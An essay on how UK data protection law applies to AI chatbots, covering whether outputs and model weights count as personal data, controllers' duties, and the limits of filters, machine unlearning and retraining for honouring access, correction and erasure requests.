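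The bankers argued that the first article meant there were reasonable grounds to suspect them of conspiring to defraud a Chinese investor of nearly $1 billion. The judge read it more literally and found that the information about Pacini was that the investor had sued, alleging a conspiracy by the firm's executives and secret profits for Pacini, and that Pacini denied it.

He was openly uneasy about the exercise. The High Court judgment gives several reasons:

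- Data mainly concerns facts, whereas meaning concerns the message that a text conveys. A minor detail may drop out of the single meaning in a libel case, but if it is false it should still count in a data protection claim.
- Libel law looks at the facts when the publisher published. A data protection claim can concern whether the information is accurate now.
- The actual readers may differ from the hypothetical one. The first article had only 41 page views in the UK in 2023, and many of those readers may have been checking on the bankers before doing business with them.

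He thought courts might deal with many of these problems better by asking whether the processing was fair. That seems sensible for chatbots too, because a court assessing fairness can consider everything the developer did and how often the model makes mistakes.

The single meaning belongs to a particular text, and a chatbot may produce a different text each time somebody enters the same prompt. A court following *Pacini* would presumably have to fix the meaning of each output that the claimant could prove, reading it together with the prompt and the conversation before it. It could not average them. If a model describes Helen Marsh correctly 999 times in 1,000 and invents the conviction once, the one output is still inaccurate personal data. If 5,000 people ask about her, the chance that at least one of them reads about the conviction is

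1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

She may struggle to prove it, though. Entering the prompt again will probably produce a correct answer, so she needs a screenshot or the developer's log. The error rate matters later, when the court considers whether the developer took every reasonable step to prevent or correct the error.

Outputs can be read one sentence at a time under this method, as long as each sentence is read in context. In *Shah* (2020), another case that Spearman discussed, Mrs Justice Collins Rice divided a news item about a political demonstrator into eight factual statements about him. *Aven* shows why context is necessary. The memorandum there named the three businessmen as leaders of the Alfa Group, and its next sentences mentioned favours passing "in both directions" between President Putin and the group. The defendant said the favours concerned a company, but Mr Justice Warby held that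 an ordinary reader would take them to involve the three men as well. An output can implicate someone in the same indirect way, by naming Helen Marsh as the practice's only nurse in one paragraph and attributing a theft to "the nurse" in another.

A developer might reply that reasonable users know a chatbot can be wrong. *AB*, a 2022 case about police summaries of reported incidents, gives this some support. Mr Justice Johnson held that the people who read such summaries understand that they record what somebody told the police, which may or may not be true. But those readers were a small group with a policing reason to look, whereas anybody can use a chatbot, often to find out facts. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* quotes a lawyer for noyb, who argued that a company can't spread false information and then correct it with a small disclaimer. This is persuasive as a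 point about meaning, because a general warning at the bottom of the screen does little to soften a sentence that gives a crime, a date and a prison term. A reply that included a statement that the model had found no record of any conviction would be different, because that qualification is part of the answer.

As of November 2025, no UK court had given judgment in a defamation claim over AI-generated content, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025), although a Belfast lawyer was reportedly preparing a group action. Someone in Holmen's position might prefer data protection law anyway, because a libel claimant has to show that the words reached somebody else, and Holmen got his answer by asking about himself.

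### From an output back to the weights

An output that is personal data does not prove that the weights were personal data before the user typed anything. Outputs are the main evidence about the weights, but a true statement about Helen Marsh can come from at least four places, and a different check applies to each:

1. **The prompt.** If the user pasted in her CV, the model may only be repeating it. Somebody can check by starting a new conversation and entering nothing but her name.
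2. **A web search.** The detail may come from a page that the service looked up while answering, a technique the ICO calls retrieval augmented generation. The check is to switch the search off.
3. **Inference.** The model may have guessed from a cue in her name. Asking the same question about similar names shows how often it would give that answer anyway.
4. **Recall.** If the model still gives a specific and unlikely detail, and does so far more often for her name than for others, it has probably retained the detail from training.

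Suppose a researcher asks a model for Helen Marsh's occupation 200 times, with search off and only her name and town in the prompt. The model answers "dental nurse" 60% of the time for her, but only 1% of the time for fifty similar names in the same town. This is strong evidence of recall. If the model gave that answer only 1% of the time for her too, each such output would still be her personal data, but the test would provide no evidence about the weights.

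A false theft conviction that appears in one of 1,000 answers about a woman is probably an accident of random sampling, and there is little reason to think that the weights connect her with crime. If it appears in 70% of answers, the weights may hold a stable but false association between her and the theft, perhaps because she gave evidence at a colleague's trial and the training data contained a newspaper report naming them both. Since false information can relate to a person, this would be inaccurate personal data in the weights as well as in the output.

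The output in Holmen's case mixed invented and accurate details. The invented murders are poor evidence that the weights held anything about him. The home town and the details of his children are better evidence, because his question contained only his name and a model would be unlikely to guess them all correctly. An investigator would still have to rule out a web search and anything he had told the service earlier as sources.

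A model's refusal to discuss a person is also unreliable evidence that its weights hold nothing about them. OpenAI told the Garante that it had trained its models to refuse prompts about private or sensitive information, except about public figures. If a model declines to discuss Helen Marsh, its weights may hold nothing about her, or it may have been trained to refuse such prompts.

The IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm* observes that regulators have mostly looked at models' outputs rather than their inner workings. This is enough for most complaints, since Helen Marsh, for example, can object to a false statement without knowing where it came from. But it does not help someone who objects to a developer publishing or selling the weights.

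### Who is responsible for an output

The law places its duties mainly on the controller, which is usually the developer when the developer runs the chatbot itself. Although the user chooses the question, the developer has chosen the training data, the filters and whether the service searches the web.

The position is less clear when another company builds a service on the developer's model. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation paper that set out the regulator's provisional thinking, describes three possibilities:

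- Both companies are controllers, because they decide the purpose and the means together.
- The developer is only a processor, meaning that it handles the data on the other company's instructions.
- The developer plays no part in the processing, because it has merely supplied a product.

The ICO expected the first to be common where the developer keeps control of the model. A company that can't see or change the choices made in training has limited influence over what the model produces, however the contract describes the company's role. By contrast, a company that downloads a model, modifies it and runs it on its own computers is likely to be a separate controller.

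If a letting agency uses a hosted chatbot to vet Helen Marsh as a tenant, the agency is a controller because it decided to assess her and chose how to do it. It is responsible for its decision to rely on the answer. The developer may be a joint controller for producing the answer, but it has no obvious responsibility for the agency's decision to reject her. An employee who types the question as part of the job normally acts for the agency, so the agency is responsible rather than the employee.

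The UK GDPR often does not apply to private users, because it exempts individuals who process personal data in the course of a purely personal or household activity. A man who asks a chatbot about his new neighbour out of curiosity, and tells his wife the answer, has no duties as a controller. The exemption does not cover the company that runs the chatbot, which remains subject to the law.

A person who posts a model's answer on a public website loses the household exemption. In *Lindqvist*, which Auld LJ cited in *Durant*, a Swedish church volunteer put details about her colleagues on a web page, and the Court of Justice held that publishing to an unlimited audience is not a household activity. The exemption also does not cover a landlord who uses the answer to choose a tenant, because letting property is a business activity even if he does it from home.

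The hardest case is a private user who runs a downloaded model on a laptop at home. If the model generates a false statement that Helen Marsh is a thief, no company has taken part in producing it, and the user is exempt from data protection law as long as he keeps it to himself. It is then possible that nobody has a data protection duty over that output. Any duty would have to come from the developer's earlier publication of the weights. The ICO treats publishing a model as processing personal data if the model contains any, so Helen Marsh's protection depends on whether the weights were her personal data.

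## What changes if weights or outputs are personal data

Suppose Helen Marsh left a dental practice in Kettering two years ago, but a chat service still usually gives it as her workplace. She asks the developer for a copy of her data, then asks it to correct the data, and then to delete it. Later, a thief steals the weights, and the developer releases a version of the model that anyone can download.

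Some of her rights apply whether or not the weights or outputs are personal data. The ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* applied people's rights to training data, fine-tuning data and user prompts, as well as to outputs. If the developer still has the staff page that names her, she can ask for that information whatever a court decides about the model.

| Event | Neither is personal data | Only outputs are | Outputs and part of the weights are |
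| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access request | Training data and users' prompts only | Also stored answers about her | Also what the developer can find by querying the model |
| Demand for correction | Does not reach the model's answers | Developer must deal with wrong answers | Developer must also deal with the wrong fact in the weights |
| Demand for deletion | Training data and prompts only | Also stored answers | Also the weights, unless the developer has a ground for refusing |
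| Theft of the weights | No data protection duty | No duty for the weights | Security duty applies, and perhaps a duty to report the theft |
| Publication of the weights | No data protection duty | No duty for publishing, only for later outputs | Developer needs a lawful basis for disclosing her data |

If neither weights nor outputs are personal data, deleting the staff page from the training data helps her only when the developer trains its next model. The current model will continue to output her old job. The view that outputs are not personal data is hard to defend, since the sentence about her job is information about her on any test.

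If only outputs are personal data, a person can get the answers about her that the developer has stored, but not an account of what the model would say about her if asked later. She can object each time the service misstates her job. When the developer publishes the weights, she has to complain to whoever runs the downloaded copy, who may be a private user not covered by data protection law.

The largest differences come if part of the weights is also her personal data. The developer would then need a lawful basis even to store the weights. If they were stolen, it would normally have to tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, it would also have to tell the people affected. It has no list of the people whose data the model has memorised, but the UK GDPR allows a public announcement where contacting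 everyone would take disproportionate effort. Most developers already guard unpublished weights because they are commercially valuable, so the UK GDPR's security duties might change how developers report breaches more than how they protect the weights.

Correction is a stronger right than erasure here. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, part of its December 2024 consultation response, explains that a developer relying on legitimate interests can refuse erasure if those interests override the person's. That exception does not apply to correction if she can prove that the data is wrong. The developer might argue that the weights accurately record where she worked when training ended, but that argument suits a dated archive better than a service that tells users she works there now.

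### Answering an access request by asking the model

Nobody can extract the part of the weights that concerns Helen Marsh, so the developer would instead query the model about her with its output filters off and use the comparison with similar names to separate recall from guesswork. It would first ask her for enough detail, such as her town and occupation, to distinguish her from other people with her name. It would then send her the answers that appear to come from recall, with a warning that some may be wrong.

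With 40 questions, 200 attempts at each and 50 comparison names, the model must produce 40 × 200 × 51 = 408,000 short answers. At 20 tokens per answer and an assumed $10 per million tokens, this costs about $80, plus the cost of the prompts. Twenty attempts at each question would cost about $8. Either costs much less than having a lawyer review a thousand emails, though a million such requests would be expensive.

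The method finds only what the questions ask about. It may also return facts about someone else named Helen Marsh, which the developer would have to remove. Marsh's right is to information, so she would not get the file itself.

According to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, the ICO wants developers to design systems that let them identify a particular person's data at every stage, including inside the model. No published method can do that for everything a language model holds about someone. Such a method would also be a much better tool for looking people up, so requiring one seems at odds with the purpose of a privacy law.

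Developers can also point to Article 11 of the UK GDPR, which exempts a controller from most of these requests if it can show that it cannot identify the person. CIPL, a data policy think tank with corporate members, argued that developers who cannot link training data to individuals should be able to rely on it. The ICO accepted this only where the developer justifies it case by case and lets the person supply more information. Article 11 looks like a poor defence when the model gives a fact in response to a name, because the request supplies the name. It is better suited to a memorised passage about a person nobody can identify.

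### Filters and edits

A filter is software around the model that checks prompts or answers and blocks some of them. If only outputs are personal data, a reliable filter gives Helen Marsh nearly everything she can ask for, because it stops the wrong sentence from appearing.

Filtering a model's outputs doesn't satisfy a right to have data deleted from its weights. Developers and industry groups told the ICO that correction and erasure should happen in the application, mainly through filters, while civil society groups pointed out how easily users get round them. The ICO replied that filters may fall short because they "do not actually remove the data from the model".

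Filters also misidentify people. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply when it was about to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A filter on the name "Helen Marsh" blocks replies about every woman with that name. To block only replies about the dental nurse from Kettering, the service has to store a record of who she is and what to suppress.

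The case for filters is stronger for correction. If the service reliably gives her current job, or no job at all, it no longer passes the inaccuracy on to anyone. A regulator could reasonably accept a filter as an interim measure for a model that never leaves the developer's computers. Editing the weights goes further, but the experiment with the US president's name showed that an edited model can still give the old answer to a related question.

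### How well unlearning works

Unlearning is further training intended to remove specific material from a model. The simplest version reverses the ordinary training step by moving each weight in the direction that makes "dental nurse" less probable after her name. Most methods add a second objective that penalises changes to the model's behaviour on everything else, because otherwise its ordinary English soon deteriorates too.

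Responses to the ICO in 2024 described unlearning mainly as a theory with no current practical use. Researchers have since tested it, and the results cast doubt on whether it amounts to deletion.

In *MUSE*, presented at a 2025 conference, Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight methods for making models with 7 billion parameters forget news articles and Harry Potter books. Most reduced verbatim recall and knowledge of the content to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage when the researchers tested whether they could still tell what the model had originally trained on. The methods also tended to damage the model's general abilities, and they worked poorly when requests came one after another, as requests from the public would.

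In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues then found that people could accidentally undo much of the forgetting by quantizing a model, which means rounding its weights to make the file smaller. People who run models on their own computers do this routinely. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the material they should have forgotten. Rounding each weight to four bits raised that to 83%.

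These unlearning methods change each weight only slightly to avoid damaging the model, so converting the weights to a smaller format can erase the changes. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.437 to 0.431, and the nearest values in the smaller format are 0.4 and 0.5, the old and new weights both round to 0.4.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others. When the facts had been learned in pretraining, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. The facts were independent of each other, so the retraining could not have supplied the answers, and most of the information must still have been in the weights.

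None of these experiments tried to remove a fact like one private person's job from a large commercial model, and a weakly learned fact may be easier to remove than a famous book. Better methods may also have appeared since. According to Privacy Laws & Business, the regulator said in October 2026 that it expected safeguards and privacy technology to "continue to mature". But the 2024 and 2025 results suggest that unlearning is more like filtering out information that is still in the weights than erasing it.

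Deletion probably does not have to be perfect. Information is no longer about an identifiable person if nobody can recover it by means reasonably likely to be used, so unlearning only has to prevent recovery by those means. A service that keeps its weights private and does not let customers retrain them might meet this standard. A published model would not if rounding its weights restores the deleted information, because people routinely round the weights of published models.

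### Retraining and publication

Retraining from the beginning without any text about Helen Marsh does remove the information, provided that the developer finds every page that repeats it. The usual estimate of the work is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

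Retraining a fairly small model would take about 500,000 hours on a processor that usefully performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $2 an hour, that would cost $1 million, and the largest models cost far more. Industry respondents told the ICO that retraining to remove someone's influence was impractical or not technically feasible. It is technically feasible for anyone who still has the training data, but "impractical" is a fair description if the aim is to grant a single request.

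Developers replace their models often, and leaving pages about one person out of the next training run takes little work. A developer could sensibly filter the current model's outputs now, exclude the person's data from the next model, and retire the old one on a known date. Whether that counts as acting "without undue delay", as the right to erasure requires, would depend on how long the person had to wait and how much harm the information could do, so a developer could take longer to remove a wrong workplace than a false conviction.

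Publishing a model removes most of these options. *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, 2025) sets out the joint position of the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority, which favours neither open nor closed release. The regulators expect a developer that publishes a model trained on personal data to plan for losing control over its use. The developer may rely on licence terms but has to show that they work in practice. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse and block it.

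A licence can forbid people to use a model to look up private individuals, but it can't ensure that everyone who downloaded the weights replaces their copy after a correction. The UK GDPR requires a controller to tell recipients about a correction or erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and it will often be impossible when the downloads were anonymous. So if the weights contain personal data, the developer has to do most of its testing before release.

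### Freedom of information requests for models

Public bodies also hold models, and a wide definition of personal data can reduce what they disclose under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act covers information "recorded in any form", which is broad enough to include a file of weights. Section 40 exempts the requester's own personal data, which is handled through a subject access request, and other people's personal data if releasing it would breach data protection law.

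Suppose a hospital trust has tuned a model on patients' letters, and a journalist requests the weights under the Freedom of Information Act. Disclosure under the Act is in effect disclosure to everybody, so granting the request would amount to publishing the model. If the weights contain nobody's personal data, section 40 doesn't apply, and the trust needs another exemption to refuse, perhaps for commercial interests or confidential information. If they contain patients' data, the trust should almost certainly refuse.

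The trust can't black out the parts of the weights that relate to patients, as it could with names in an ordinary document, so it has to withhold the whole file because of a small part of it. The journalist would do better to ask for the test results, the contract and a description of the training data.

The cost rules also fit the problem badly. A public body can refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would cost more than £600 for central government or £450 for most other bodies, with staff time counted at £25 an hour. Copying one file takes minutes. The hard work is testing it for personal data, and time spent considering exemptions does not count towards the limit. A body facing weeks of tests would have to argue that the burden made the request vexatious, which is difficult to establish.

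No tribunal or ICO decision on a request for weights appears to have been published by early December 2026. The nearest cases concern how public bodies use AI. In *Elsbury* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal ordered HMRC to confirm or deny that it held information about using AI to examine claims for research and development tax relief. HMRC had refused because of the risk to tax collection, not because of personal data. Outputs cause less difficulty, because an official can read a chat exchange line by line and remove a name. In March 2025, *New Scientist* reported that it had obtained the ChatGPT exchanges of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, through a freedom of information request.

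### The burden on controllers

Auld LJ worried in *Durant* that a wide reading of "relate to" would let people use the right of access to get documents for litigation, and the FSA's argument was partly about workload. AI models make both concerns somewhat stronger. Of the 28 responses to the ICO's consultation on people's rights, 11 came from the creative industries, whose main dispute with developers is over copyright. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her books could well try a subject access request first.

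Chatbots also make requests easier to write. The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (November 2026) describes requests that are long, repetitive and very broad, and that sometimes cite foreign laws or cases that don't exist. These requests are still valid if the person clearly wants their own information.

In *The law of everything* (2018), the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova argued that almost any information can relate to a person once somebody collects it to influence people, and that technology keeps making more people identifiable. She gave the example of a nightlife street in Eindhoven fitted with sensors, where even the weather could become personal data because the project used it to predict and manage how visitors behaved. She thought a law that imposes demanding duties on everything would become impossible to maintain.

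Purtova's argument is a good reason not to treat an entire file of weights as the personal data of everyone whose page was used in training. It is a weaker reason to exclude the facts a model has retained, since "Helen Marsh is a dental nurse" is about her in a way that rainfall is not. Purtova suggested that the law stop using personal data as its foundation and instead provide remedies for the harms that information causes. She did not propose a return to something like *Durant*.

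The usual reply is to keep the definition wide and limit the duties. Section 78 of the 2025 Act, *Searches in response to data subjects' requests*, limits the duty to give access to what the controller can provide after "a reasonable and proportionate search". Ashfords' *The Data (Use and Access) Act* explains that case law and ICO guidance already contained this limit, and Simply-Docs' *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) adds that the law treats the section as having been in force since 1 January 2024. For Helen Marsh's request, asking the model a few dozen questions would probably be a sufficient search. Weeks of expert work to detect a faint statistical trace of the staff page would not be proportionate unless the trace could reveal something serious.

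A developer may limit its search to what is proportionate, but it must still search. Thompson (2026), in *DSARs and the Reasonable and Proportionate Search Standard*, notes that the High Court found HMRC's search too narrow in *Ashley*. A developer that refused to query its own model at all would struggle to show that it had met the standard.

The Court of Appeal held in *Dawson-Damer* (2017) that a controller cannot refuse a request merely because the person wants the information for a lawsuit, so part of what Auld LJ feared is now lawful. The harm is limited because the litigant gets only information about herself, with enough context to understand it. The novelist might learn what the model retains about her life, but a list of the books in the training collection is mostly not information about her.

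This reply works well for access but less well for other duties, and people who worry about a wide definition are right that proportionality does not soften all of them. Section 78 does not limit correction or deletion. Developers need a lawful basis even when compliance is expensive, and the rules on health and other sensitive data are stricter still. If a model can reveal that a named private person has HIV, the developer needs a specific legal condition for holding that information, even if the file contains billions of other numbers.

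In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice considered whether the consequences of calling something personal data could justify a narrower definition. The Irish regulator and government objected that classifying an exam script as personal data would give candidates rights of access and correction. The Court held that these consequences could not affect the classification. It also noted that if the script were not personal data, candidates would lose all the law's safeguards for it, not just those two rights.

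That seems right about burden, but not about every kind of consequence. When the words "relating to" leave real doubt, a judge may reasonably ask whether a reading would serve the purposes of the law, as the judge in *Ashley* did, or whether it would make a house price index everybody's personal data. The controller's costs are a much worse guide because they depend on how it chose to store the information. A definition based on them would cover the doctor's specialty in a card index but not the same specialty in a model that millions of people can question. Developers would also have an incentive to build systems that are hard to search.

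If the duties are unworkable for models, Parliament can change them. It could provide that a developer meets a demand for deletion by blocking the information at once and leaving it out of the next training run, with stricter rules for weights the developer intends to publish. The regulator has already raised the problem with the government. A court that instead narrowed the definition of personal data could not adjust each duty separately, so it would remove the security duty along with the paperwork.
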